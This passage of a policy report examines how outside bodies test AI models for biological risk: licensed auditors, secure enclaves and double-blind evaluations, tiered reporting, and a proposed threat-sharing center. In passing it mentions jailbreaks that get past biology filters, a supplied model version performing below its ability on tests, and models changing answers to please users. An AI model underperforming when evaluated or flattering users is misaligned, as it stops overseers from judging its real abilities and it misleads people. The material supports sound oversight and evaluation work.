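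The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes a biosecurity system in which the government would set the level of safety and license private firms to enforce it. The proposal builds on an idea from the economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Developers would have to pay for audits and red-teaming, and the auditors could impose requirements and fines. NIST and CAISI would write technical standards for the auditors to apply.

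The guaranteed demand should attract money and people to a field that now depends on grants and occasional contracts. Private auditors could also pay more than the government does, and change their methods faster than Congress can change a law. The main danger is that auditors might favor the companies that pay them, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. To prevent this, the Belfer Center proposes that developers fund the system without choosing their auditors or paying them directly. It also proposes limits on auditors taking jobs at companies they have audited.

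That separation is the most valuable part of the proposal, and it would improve voluntary testing too. At present a developer can pick the evaluator, agree the terms and decide whether to invite the same group back. A common fund that assigned evaluators in rotation would weaken the developer's influence, even without licences or fines. But the Belfer Center's plan focuses on whether companies have adequate safeguards. Auditors would also need to measure what a model can do without safeguards, which would require the power to demand a version with them removed.

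The proposal could suit large companies better than small ones, which would find audits harder to afford. David Sacks, whom the Belfer Center cites as a critic, argues that complex regulation favours incumbents in this way. The Belfer Center responds that requirements should scale with a model's abilities and risks. This would spare most small developers, but not one that releases a powerful model for anyone to download.

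### Where outside evaluators fall short

Evaluators without clearances lack the knowledge of threats that CAISI can get from other agencies. For one of its question sets, SecureBio asked a panel of experts which pathogens were most worrying and chose from their answers, so the set reflects what those experts thought to mention.

This matters less for measuring ability than for judging danger. Most of the biology a model could teach is public, and virologists can tell whether its advice is right. Officials can combine a published score with secret information without telling SecureBio anything in return, although its tests would be better if they could sometimes tell it that a topic deserved more questions. The indicators the NNSA gave Anthropic show that an agency can occasionally pass on such a hint without revealing the secret behind it.

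Evaluators' dependence on developers is harder to address. The Frontier Model Forum says that, "where appropriate", outside assessments can confirm a company's findings, make them more robust and add expertise. As long as testing is voluntary, the company decides when an outside assessment is appropriate. AEF-1 requires evaluators to report poor access, but an evaluator that a company never invites has no assessment to report on.

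Evaluators can study a public model without permission, but refusals limit what they learn. RAND tested how well seven AI agents could choose and use biological software, and found that the best models picked a suitable tool about 80% of the time but struggled to complete a whole workflow. The Anthropic models refused most of the tasks, so the study revealed much less about them, as *Five Things* noted. The most successful agent used GLM-5.1, which anyone can download. Unless developers cooperate, independent evaluators may therefore learn more about open models than about well-protected commercial ones.

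Security is usually weaker outside government. A national laboratory has guarded buildings, isolated networks and staff who face prosecution if they leak. A nonprofit that stores dangerous questions and a model's answers to them is an easier target for a foreign intelligence service. In 2025, SecureBio obtained funding for work on operational security. It reserves the right to change or decline a test if protections against misuse are inadequate.

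Holding less material worth stealing is the better protection. The VCT leaves out overtly hazardous material, and Hong and colleagues' tasks were harmless, so a secure government site would add cost and delay to tests like these for little benefit. A railfree model's successful attempts to evade DNA screening are more sensitive, because a thief could use them directly. An evaluator could run such a test on the developer's computers and keep only the scores, but it would then have to trust the developer's systems and could not easily recheck the answers later.

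Few groups can do this work, and the same people and funders appear repeatedly. SecureBio staff helped with the laboratory trial, and the AI industry's Forum helped pay for it and probably for some of SecureBio's research. The trial and the STREAM reporting standard also share an author. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it means two apparently independent findings may have the same blind spots.

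The shortage would become serious if laws made outside tests compulsory. If five developers each released six important models a year and each biological assessment took one team two weeks, the assessments would take 60 team-weeks a year. That is more than one team could supply, and the releases would not be evenly spaced. The problem may be visible in Reflection AI's report on Beam, which names outside companies that tested the model's resistance to manipulation and its hacking abilities, but no outside specialist in biology.

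More money would help create more evaluators, as the Belfer Center expects, but training a virologist takes years, and AI companies are trying to hire the same people. Sharing tests is quicker than training new evaluators. Reflection AI reported a VCT score without bringing SecureBio in, so outsiders could compare its model with others. But the score didn't show them the kind of problem SecureBio's biologists found in 22 hours with GPT-5.5, such as refusals that contained the answer.

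## Testing a model without either side revealing its secrets

An outside evaluator usually tests a commercial model by sending questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could read and keep them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but the developer would then have to hand over a copy of its most valuable product. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to hide.

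Bucknall and colleagues describe the privacy problem as mutual when each side requires something the other wants to keep private. In a biology test, the evaluator may need a version of the model with its safeguards removed, which the developer would rather not share. The developer may need to see the questions its model answered too well in order to fix it, but the evaluator wants to keep them secret. A developer could also submit one version for testing and release another, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works.

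### Harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones

The cheapest solution is to test something harmless that takes the same skill, as Los Alamos planned to do with insulin. A stand-in is useful only if models that do well on it also do well on the hazardous task. An agency could check this as follows:

1. Biologists with clearances list the skills that the hazardous task requires.
2. Biologists without clearances write harmless questions that need the same skills.
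3. Cleared staff put both sets of questions to a range of models on a secure computer.
4. If the harmless scores predict the hazardous ones, the agency gives the harmless questions to outside evaluators and locks the others away.

The comparison is easy to get wrong because newer models are better at almost everything. Even a French grammar test might rank them in the same order as a test of weapons knowledge. The agency would need models of similar general ability that differ in how well they do at biology, and there may be few of them.

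DualChem, which Scale AI made with CAISI, is the nearest public example, though it covers chemistry rather than biology. Its research lead told FedScoop that a typical question might ask how to synthesise a protein, because people can use the same process to make something good or something bad. Models and experts differed considerably in how dangerous they rated each question, which is a reason not to let models choose the stand-in questions. Neither Scale nor CAISI appears to have published a comparison of DualChem scores with scores on secret questions.

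A good stand-in can stop working when developers change how they train their models. If a company removes papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, its model may still do well on questions about harmless viruses, and the test will then overstate the danger. The test could also understate the danger of a specialised model trained mainly on dangerous pathogens. Cleared staff would therefore have to repeat the comparison for new kinds of model, and outsiders would have to trust them that the stand-in still worked.

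### A computer that neither side can look inside

If the real questions have to stay secret, both sides can give their material to a host they trust. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme in which data owners submit test sets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a separate environment so that nobody can train on the data. Genomics is one of the first subjects, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. But the host can see both sides' material, and a developer may not want to give a government agency its best model.

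*TRUCE* (2024) compares a trusted host with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down. Each chip uses secret numbers built in by the manufacturer to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Before sending any secrets, each side checks that this fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.

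Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave to test a model:

1. The developer prepares the model, and the evaluator prepares the questions and the code for running them. Each can give the other a fake version to practise with.
2. One side rents the enclave from a cloud company. This lets it switch the enclave off but gives it no other special powers.
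3. Both sides check the fingerprint.
4. Both upload their material through encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out trade secrets if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they chose in advance.

The nonprofit OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that coordinates these steps. In 2024, OpenMined tried the method with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. The evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds of that, so people spent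 about 96% of the time agreeing on what to run and approving it. The researcher running the test could also see the model's internal design, which a company would not accept for a secret model.

### The 2026 pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test in which both sides had something to protect. AVERI, a nonprofit research institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with their own private prompts. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, owned by the benchmarking group MLCommons. These prompts covered chemical and biological hazards as well as subjects such as cyberattacks and self-harm. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies.

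The partners have not published any scores, so the pilot is evidence that two organisations can agree to work this way, but not that the method produces a better biology test. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was also a small model, and Google had already released much stronger ones.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators still had to trust Google quite a lot. In principle, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to conspire to break an enclave's privacy. But Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its own service verified the fingerprint. Google also kept some of the software for running the model secret because replacing it with open-source code would have taken too much work. AVERI knew that it could not inspect everything and accepted the arrangement. An independent verification service would remove part of this reliance on Google, but the secret code would still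 go uninspected.

Mistakes in the software may be a bigger risk than a conspiracy. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in an enclave system that WhatsApp uses to run AI on private messages. Eight were serious enough that they might have let attackers get around the privacy protections. The system uses the same AMD and Nvidia security technology as the 2024 trial. The audit led to fixes, which is a good reason to check an enclave before putting dangerous questions in it.

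Scaling up would also create new risks. The pilot's model fitted on one graphics processor, but the largest models need many working together. An observer might learn something about a model from the timing of messages between the processors.

A more basic problem for biology is that hazardous material can still leave the enclave. If software marks the answers, the enclave can release only a score, but experts often need to read the answers, as AVERI's staff did, and may then hold hazardous ones outside it. If the developer can't see the questions or replies, it can't tell which replies to block unless the evaluator says so. It also can't notice if a dishonest evaluator uses a model with its safeguards removed for something other than testing.

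The method is still worth developing because it stops a developer from training its model to fail the test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this as a particularly important reason to hide the questions. An agency could also use questions based on secret knowledge without getting clearances for the developer's engineers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) suggests that government bodies could use the method for highly sensitive tests. Officials would first have to approve the computer for classified material.

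CAISI's agreement with OpenMined could lead to such tests. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the reasons for confidential testing, but the only specific use it mentions is measuring effects such as workers' productivity. CAISI does not appear to have published a pilot, so there is no public evidence yet that it has used an enclave to test for biological risk.

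The technology also won't remove the slow human work. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine outside testing will need simpler bureaucracy as well as better infrastructure, and the 2024 trial supports this. If lawyers and engineers have to negotiate every test, a developer's 30-day window could end before testing begins.

### Cleared staff inside companies

A government can also give a few company employees security clearances and tell them what it found. The company nominates an engineer, officials investigate her background, and an agency briefs her in a secure room. She then improves the model's safeguards without telling her uncleared colleagues why.

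That last step is hard because if she asks a colleague to block questions about one obscure laboratory technique, the colleague can guess that it matters. She could hide it among nine others, leaving the colleague a one in ten chance of guessing correctly, but legitimate researchers would then lose help with nine techniques for no safety benefit. She might do better to ask the colleague to block a whole field that the company already had reasons to restrict.

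Companies also can't expect to use this at once if they arrange it only after an alarming result. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes a similar problem for governments that want outside technical experts in a crisis. Even the fast hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A company could get clearances for a few people in advance, but they might have left or changed jobs by the time it needed them.

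### Tiered reporting

Testers can reduce the need for clearances by writing different reports for different readers. A few cleared people get the full results, the developer gets a sanitised finding, and the public gets a verdict. The agency decides what goes into each report before the test, because afterwards officials may be tempted to withhold embarrassing results.

Suppose a tester divides a hazardous process into seven steps and tries a new model 20 times on each. On six steps, the model does no better than its predecessor. On the remaining step, experts judge its advice usable in 16 attempts, compared with 3 for its predecessor.

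| Reader | What the reader is told | What the reader could still infer |
|---|---|---|
| A few cleared officials and scientists | The step, the questions, the replies, the experts' corrections, and whether real attackers have struggled with this step | Almost nothing is left to infer, but anyone who stole the report could use it |
| The developer | The broad field, the rise from 3 to 16 successes out of 20, and the fact that the model helps by troubleshooting | Probably the step itself, by trying likely questions on its own model |
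| The public | The model has crossed a risk threshold, and the developer is adding safeguards | The new model is more useful to attackers than the old one, and perhaps the general topic |

The developer could also learn the step from retests. Suppose the broad field contains 50 topics. The developer blocks half of them and asks the tester to check again. If the problem is gone, the dangerous topic is in the blocked half. Otherwise, it is in the other half. Six rounds are enough to identify one topic in 50. A developer might do something similar by accident while narrowing a filter that blocks too many harmless questions.

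The tester could limit the number of retests, but it may be more sensible to accept that the developer's safety staff will learn the topic. They already control a model that gives the dangerous answer, and knowing the topic lets them fix it more precisely. Sanitising the finding would then mainly protect against careless circulation within the company. It would protect even less if the tester ran the questions on the developer's computers and the company logged them.

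Outsiders could also infer what a test found by asking the model a range of questions before and after the new safeguards and seeing which ones it starts to refuse. A wider filter would hide the topic better but turn away more legitimate researchers. Releasing several filter changes together would make it harder to tell which one was a response to the test, without hindering researchers much.

If the tester normally publishes a verdict within two weeks, a month of silence may suggest bad news. It would help if the tester followed a fixed timetable and published a neutral notice whenever it withheld a result while the developer worked on a fix. But it would have to use the same notice for routine delays, or readers would soon learn that the notice meant a problem had been found.

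The public also has to decide whether to believe the verdict. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that an evaluation can't serve as a second opinion on a company's claims if the criteria or the evaluators are secret. The tester in this example could publish both, along with the number of steps and attempts, without naming any of the steps. A cleared scientist from another organisation could read the full report and check whether the verdict matched it.

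This kind of reporting has some precedent. At a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in March 2026, a participant pointed to the State Department's reports on chemical weapons programmes, which inform public debate without breaking classification rules. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also records a warning from panellists that deciding what governments could safely disclose about biological weapons would take significant work. That seems right, and it is another reason for agencies to write the templates before they have a result.

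### Existing ways of passing on findings

A tester and a developer need a way to share tiered reports with others. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. For example, a company that discovered a new jailbreak that got past its biology filters could warn competitors that it would probably work on their models too.

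Sharing through the Forum is voluntary. A company may hold back because it doesn't want rivals to know about a weakness, or because competitors that pool information can run into antitrust law. The Forum also has no intelligence about real attackers to give its members.

Developers also talk to government testers directly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily communication during critical phases of testing. Talking directly is probably the quickest way to fix a problem in one model, but other developers don't automatically learn about the problem.

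Cybersecurity is getting a more formal system, which has no equivalent in biology. The Treasury will lead an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that works with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and decide which fixes to distribute first, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

### The proposed AI Threat Fusion Center

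On 15 July 2026 Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at GovAI, proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body where companies and government could share classified information about AI threats. She used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran the Bacchus project described earlier. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) recommends that the center start with biological risks.

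Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and replies, dangerous capabilities, and evidence that foreign actors were targeting or misusing their models. They would withhold proprietary information and logs that identified users. The government would supply intelligence about real threats, often as "tear line" reports, which leave out the most secret material so that more people can read them. The NNSA did something similar when it turned nuclear secrets into a list of indicators for Anthropic. The center would also run classified tests of models and advise on whether publishing particular findings would be dangerous.

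Suppose a person asks one company's model about growing a microbe, a second company's model about storing it, and a third's about spreading it. Each company might see one odd but defensible question. Analysts at a center that received reports from all three companies could notice the pattern, if the reports included enough detail to connect the questions. This is the best argument for a shared center over separate agreements.

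Officials would also learn from the companies. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that government lacks the companies' expertise in how AI fails, such as when a model changes its answers to please the user. An official who didn't know that models do this might take a model's agreement with a bad plan as evidence that the plan would work.

A permanent channel would also let people build trust before an emergency. In June 2026, the government forced two models offline, and Hersman describes its dealings with Anthropic at the time as a "pickup game" with improvised rules. She thinks improvising would be harder in a biological crisis, because the information is more sensitive and there are fewer established ways to share it.

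Export controls give companies another reason to stay silent. Hersman notes that a laboratory can face civil or criminal penalties for passing on controlled information related to weapons, so saying nothing may be safer than sharing a warning. A formal body could set out who may receive a finding and how to send it. It could also reduce the antitrust risk by combining anonymised reports itself, so that competitors did not exchange them directly. But it could not exempt anyone from export law on its own authority, so Congress might have to act.

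A June 2026 presidential memorandum gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with companies, including to share threat intelligence. Hersman hoped these partnerships would include her center. The 120 days ended in early October, and the government does not appear to have announced any.

### Civil liberties, cost and clearances

The center could become a way for intelligence agencies to read what people ask AI models. Removing names would not always protect users, since a prompt describing an unpublished experiment may identify the scientist who wrote it. False alarms make this worse, because if a company forwarded every conversation flagged by the biology filter in the earlier example, the government would receive about 1,000 innocent conversations for every dangerous one.

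Hersman would bar the center from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement, and would bar officials from using what companies shared to punish those companies. These rules would encourage companies to take part, but they are hard to reconcile with the center's purpose. If analysts found someone making a weapon, they would have to tell the police. The rules would therefore need an exception for serious threats, narrow enough that officials could not use it for ordinary crimes. Human reviewers at the company could also discard obvious false alarms before sending anything to the center.

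The proposal also has a problem with independence, because companies would help govern a body that tested their models. Hersman suggests attracting companies with protection from some legal liability, but a company might then report a weakness mainly to protect itself from the consequences. The center could avoid part of this problem by sharing intelligence and leaving the evaluations to CAISI or another body that companies don't help run.

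Hersman does not estimate the cost of the center, which would need secure offices, cleared staff and computers approved for classified work. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that shortages of classified computing already delay or end government AI projects. Hersman suggests that companies could share the costs and lend staff, which would help with the difference in pay. This arrangement would also make the center more dependent on the companies whose models it tested.

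The staff would be hard to find, whatever the salary. Buchanan and colleagues report that almost no one works between the public and private sides of biosecurity. Hersman expects clearances for company employees to remain slow and limited to US citizens, so she recommends a small permanent group of cleared experts, with one-off briefings for others when necessary. That would get a warning to a company faster than a full clearance would. But the engineer best able to fix the model may be a foreign citizen, who would have to work from what the agency chose to include in a tear line report.

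## What the cases show about combining evaluators

In most of the arrangements described so far, a developer supplies a model and somebody else supplies questions, biologists or a secure room. They differ more in who learns the result and who may share it. The table compares these arrangements, with Anthropic's own testing in the top row as a baseline.

| Arrangement | Model | Questions or tasks | Threat knowledge | Who sees the results | Who may publish | Known effect on a release |
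|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | Anthropic | Anthropic and its contractors | Misuse of its own services | Anthropic | Anthropic, with redactions | Decides each model's safeguards |
| OpenAI and Los Alamos | OpenAI | Both partners | Los Alamos | Both partners | Terms not public | None |
| Anthropic and the NNSA | Anthropic | NNSA | NNSA | NNSA in full, Anthropic in part | NNSA for the findings, Anthropic for its filter | None, but it led to a filter |
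| CAISI | Developers | CAISI and other agencies | Other agencies | CAISI, agencies and, in part, the developer | CAISI, until officials told it to stop | None for biology |
| June 2026 order (hacking only) | Developers | NSA, Treasury and Homeland Security | NSA | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" | Neither side has to | None |
| UK's AISI | Developers | AISI and its suppliers | Defence and health agencies | AISI, the developer and security partners | AISI | None |
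| SecureBio | Developers | SecureBio | Little beyond open science | SecureBio and the developer | SecureBio, after a check for trade secrets | None |
| Google's double-blind pilot | Google | AVERI and Singapore's institute | Little beyond open science | The two evaluators | Terms not public | None |

In biology, no outside evaluator's result is publicly known to have stopped, delayed or changed the release of a model. Some may have done so in secret, and a company that fixes a problem before launch has little reason to announce it. The NNSA's work led to a filter, but Anthropic applied it to models that people were already using. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was about hacking and came through export controls. So there is decent evidence that combining evaluators produces more information, but very little evidence that the information changes what companies release.

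Few evaluators both understand the threats and are free to publish their findings. SecureBio can publish most of what it finds but knows little about real attackers, while the NNSA knows a lot about them but can publish little. AISI comes closest to having both, but it does not publish its verdicts on developers' risk thresholds.

### The argument for combining evaluators

The case for adding evaluators rests on four premises:

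1. No single group has all the expertise that a good test needs.
2. Different groups miss different things.
3. Developers build better safeguards when evaluators share what they find.
4. The partners can keep the added risk of a leak small.

The argument needs all four. For example, if every evaluator misses the same danger, adding another evaluator adds a risk of leaks without finding anything new.

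### Does any group have all the expertise?

The nuclear work supports this premise best. Without clearances, Anthropic's staff could not compare Claude's answers with real weapon designs, however much the company spent.

The premise is weaker in biology because money can buy most of the expertise. Anthropic hires panels of biologists, and AISI employs its own. Neither can hire someone to reveal where a real group got stuck trying to make a weapon, because governments control that information. A developer also can't evaluate itself independently. These are good reasons to bring in an intelligence agency and an outside evaluator, but they don't show that a third or fourth group of virologists would help.

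A partnership can also include experts without using their knowledge, as Los Alamos may have done in its study with OpenAI. It can also bring experts in late, as the H5N1 review did with intelligence units.

There may also be too few experts. The Belfer Center points out that companies and the bodies that oversee them need the same few specialists. Steph Guerra of RAND, for example, explained on a podcast that RAND (2026) released in October that she had previously built up the government's capacity to test AI models at NIST. Her move strengthened RAND but left a gap at NIST. If three evaluators in a partnership all hire the same virologist as a consultant, the partnership still gets only one opinion on viruses.

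### Do different groups miss different things?

Combining evaluators sometimes reveals more than one evaluator would find alone. SecureBio's biologists noticed that some of GPT-5.5's refusals contained the answer, which a simple count of refusals would have missed. AISI found that models greatly helped novices write laboratory instructions, while the 153-person trial found no clear benefit in the laboratory itself.

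In both examples, though, the difference came mainly from the method. A single organisation that ran question sets, long conversations and a laboratory trial might have found all of this. Separate organisations add something when they have different incentives or hire different kinds of people, and those differences are hard to see from outside.

Different evaluators are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The field is small, so they often share tests, people and funders. Evaluators of commercial models also depend on the version the developer supplies. If that version performs below its ability on biology questions, it may do so for every evaluator.

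Evaluators also all have the same gap in their testing, because none of them can safely test the whole process of making a weapon. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra calls the tests "snapshots". If a model helps most with a step that nobody can safely test, adding more evaluators would not reveal that.

The partners could use a method ecologists use to count animals to estimate how many weaknesses they have both missed. Suppose two evaluators examine the same model without comparing notes. One finds 12 ways round its safeguards, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second evaluator found half of the first one's 12, so its 10 are probably about half of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of about 20. The two evaluators have found 16 between them, so about four remain.

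This estimate assumes that the evaluators search independently. If they use similar methods, they will find many of the same weaknesses, and the estimate of how many remain will be too low. Even so, the comparison would take little work, and the partners could publish the three counts without describing any of the weaknesses. None of the partnerships in the table appears to have done this for biology.

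### Do shared findings improve safeguards?

The NNSA's filter is again the best example, because Anthropic could not have written the list of indicators without the agency. AISI's results also fit the premise, since its testers took much longer to get round a newer model's biological safeguards than an older model's. How much credit AISI deserves is hard to know, because developers were working on their safeguards anyway.

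Sharing results helps only if the developer learns enough to act, which classification can prevent. The developer also has to control the model, so a warning comes too late once people have copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Guerra's team at RAND tested several such models and found that their abilities were comparable to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove.

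Findings also go out of date. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a result should apply only to the version, tools and use that the evaluator examined. A model that refuses dangerous questions in a chat window may behave differently when a company connects it to biological software. An evaluator may therefore find a real problem in one product without telling the developer much about the next.

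### Can the partners contain the risk of leaks?

Evaluators have several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. SecureBio leaves overtly hazardous material out of its virology test, the NNSA gave Anthropic indicators instead of secrets, and Google's pilot kept the evaluators' questions from the company. No leak of hazardous biological information from any of these arrangements has been publicly confirmed, which is mildly reassuring, although an organisation that suffered one would have good reasons not to disclose it.

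*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) listed as an open question how developers could run sensitive evaluations without leaking classified data. It suggested guaranteeing that the data would be deleted, or testing on government hardware in secure facilities. The NNSA had already tested Claude in a top-secret computing environment. A deletion guarantee is weaker because the agency can't easily prove that nobody kept a copy, and people who read the answers will remember some of them.

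The main difficulty is that security measures can remove the benefits of working together. Clearance requirements exclude most academic virologists, and an enclave can prevent the developer from seeing the model replies it needs to block. The fourth premise is therefore easiest to defend for tests that contain little sensitive information. When tests contain a lot of it, the partners may have to give up some of the expertise that justified the partnership.

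### A worked example of misses and leaks

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. All the inputs are invented because no evaluator appears to have published how often it misses dangerous capabilities or leaks its material.

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability. Evaluators A and B would each miss it with probability 0.4, and evaluator C would miss it with probability 0.3. Each of the three has a 0.02 chance of leaking something harmful. If any evaluator finds the capability, the developer fixes the problem.

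If the evaluators' errors are independent, A and B both miss the capability with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding C reduces the chance that all three miss it to 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.048, but raises the chance of at least one leak from 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% to 1 − 0.98³ = 5.88%.

Adding C therefore cuts the chance of a miss by 11.2 percentage points and raises the chance of a leak by 1.92 points. The first number is about 5.8 times the second, so adding C is worthwhile if a leak would be less than about 5.8 times as harmful as a miss.

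The answer changes a lot if C tends to fail when A and B do. What matters is how often C misses a capability that A and B have both missed already:

| Chance that C misses what A and B both missed | Chance that all three miss | C is worth adding if a leak costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 4.8% | 5.8 times a miss |
| 60% | 9.6% | 3.3 times a miss |
| 80% | 12.8% | 1.7 times a miss |
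| 100% | 16% | Never worth adding |

The bottom row could describe three evaluators who use the same questions, none of which tests for the dangerous capability. C could still have the best overall record, missing only 30% of dangerous capabilities, but it would miss every one that A and B both miss. Adding C would then increase the risk of a leak without improving safety.

Several other assumptions favour adding C. The calculation assumes that the model is dangerous. If only one model in five is dangerous, and a leak does the same harm whether or not the model is dangerous, C is worth adding only if a leak does less than about 1.2 times as much harm as a miss. A leak from the test of a harmless model would probably do less harm, because there would be no dangerous answers to steal, so a realistic threshold would lie between 1.2 and 5.8. The calculation also assumes that developers act on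 every warning. If they act on only half, the original threshold falls from 5.8 to 2.9.

More evaluators also produce more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a danger, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from about 10% with two evaluators to about 14% with three. A false alarm can force a developer to delay a useful model or add filters that block legitimate researchers.

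The benefit of adding evaluators also shrinks quickly. A fourth evaluator identical to C would reduce the chance of a miss by only another 3.4 percentage points, but would add almost as much risk of a leak as C did. It would be worth adding only if a leak were less than about 1.8 times as harmful as a miss.

By contrast, giving C less to leak helps a lot. If C used harmless stand-in questions and its chance of a harmful leak fell from 2% to 0.2%, the threshold would rise from 5.8 to 58. The stand-ins would have to detect the dangerous capability as reliably as the original questions, which is hard to check. But an evaluator with a new method and nothing dangerous on its computers is a much better addition than one that copies the secret test.

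### Stein and colleagues on public and private evaluators

The calculation does not show whether the extra evaluator should be a government body or a private one. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine existing systems of inspection and audit, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. It found that public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where the risks were greater and where a few large firms dominated the industry.

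They turned this pattern into a way of deciding who should test AI:

1. Decide how critical the test is. A test is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risk is poorly understood, the information is sensitive, or the developer's claims are expensive to check.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them.
3. Choose an evaluator whose strengths match. Critical tests should go to a public body or to experts whom it appoints, while private firms can do more of the routine work.

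Stein and colleagues also divide each test into writing it, collecting the evidence and judging the result. A different group can do each part. For example, university virologists could write the questions, a developer could run them, and officials with security clearances could judge whether the answers would help a known type of attacker.

Under this approach, private evaluators could run most black-box question sets, seeing only the model's inputs and outputs. They could also check a company's management and much of its security. Government should be directly involved when a test concerns national security and requires sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Stein and colleagues name chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as an area where details of a model's weaknesses could reveal how to misuse it. They recommend security clearances for people who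 do the deepest tests of highly capable models.

Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. When they scaled existing inspectorates to the size of the American AI industry at the time, they got 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They call these estimates rough, and the highest figure is 20 times the lowest. Even the lowest range is far above the 20 or so people in AISI's chemistry and biology team, though the estimates cover all risks, not only chemical and biological ones.

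The paper makes a good case that different tests need different evaluators. It is weaker evidence that government does the critical ones better, because Stein and colleagues describe how existing systems work and did not measure their effectiveness. They also relied on indirect measures, such as judging how uncertain an industry's risks were partly from the length of its technical standards. Nuclear inspectors might work for the government as much because the industry began in wartime secrecy as because public inspection works best.

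Recent American experience also challenges their assumption that the public can scrutinise public bodies, which is partly why they rate those bodies as highly independent. When officials stop CAISI from publishing its assessments or classify the standard that a model must meet, most of that scrutiny disappears. An agency whose results are secret remains independent of the developer, but outsiders can no longer tell whether it is independent of political pressure.

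Stein and colleagues' middle option, in which the government appoints outside experts, deals with part of this problem. The developer does not choose or pay the evaluator, so the evaluator has less reason to be lenient. SecureBio's contract with CAISI is a small example, though it would be a better one if SecureBio could publish the results.

### Later arguments for private evaluators

Several later papers agree that developers should not judge themselves but propose a larger role for private evaluators than Stein and colleagues did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a range of commercial and nonprofit auditors with deep, secure access to companies' private information. This would avoid relying entirely on governments to have enough skill and capacity and to keep up with the technology. SecureBio's test of a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards removed suggests that a private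 group can do some of the sensitive work that Stein and colleagues would usually assign to government.

The Belfer Center prefers its licensed-auditor model over direct government regulation, partly because a poorly funded agency may come to depend on the companies it oversees. It considers compulsory insurance as another way to create demand for testing. An insurer would want an honest result because it would pay for some of the harm. But insurers would struggle to price the risk of an AI-enabled biological attack or work out who was liable, and the losses could exceed what they could pay. The Belfer Center suggests that Congress could guarantee protection above a set level of liability, which would expose taxpayers to the largest losses.

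Kalkar and colleagues are more worried that developers set the terms of private testing and sometimes pay for it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" access. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication have already put the evaluators' independence at risk.

Embedding evaluators with the developer's staff could work well for biology in one respect, because the evaluators could read hazardous answers on the developer's computers without taking copies away. It would not give them secret knowledge about attackers. Evaluators who share an office with the staff may also adopt their assumptions, which would make the two groups' errors less independent.

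American lawmakers have mostly followed the private approach. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have their catastrophic-risk assessments independently audited every year, starting in 2028. California's law of September 2026 creates an official designation for evaluators but does not require developers to use designated evaluators. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. Developers release models so often that a six-monthly assessment could easily describe a model the company had already replaced.

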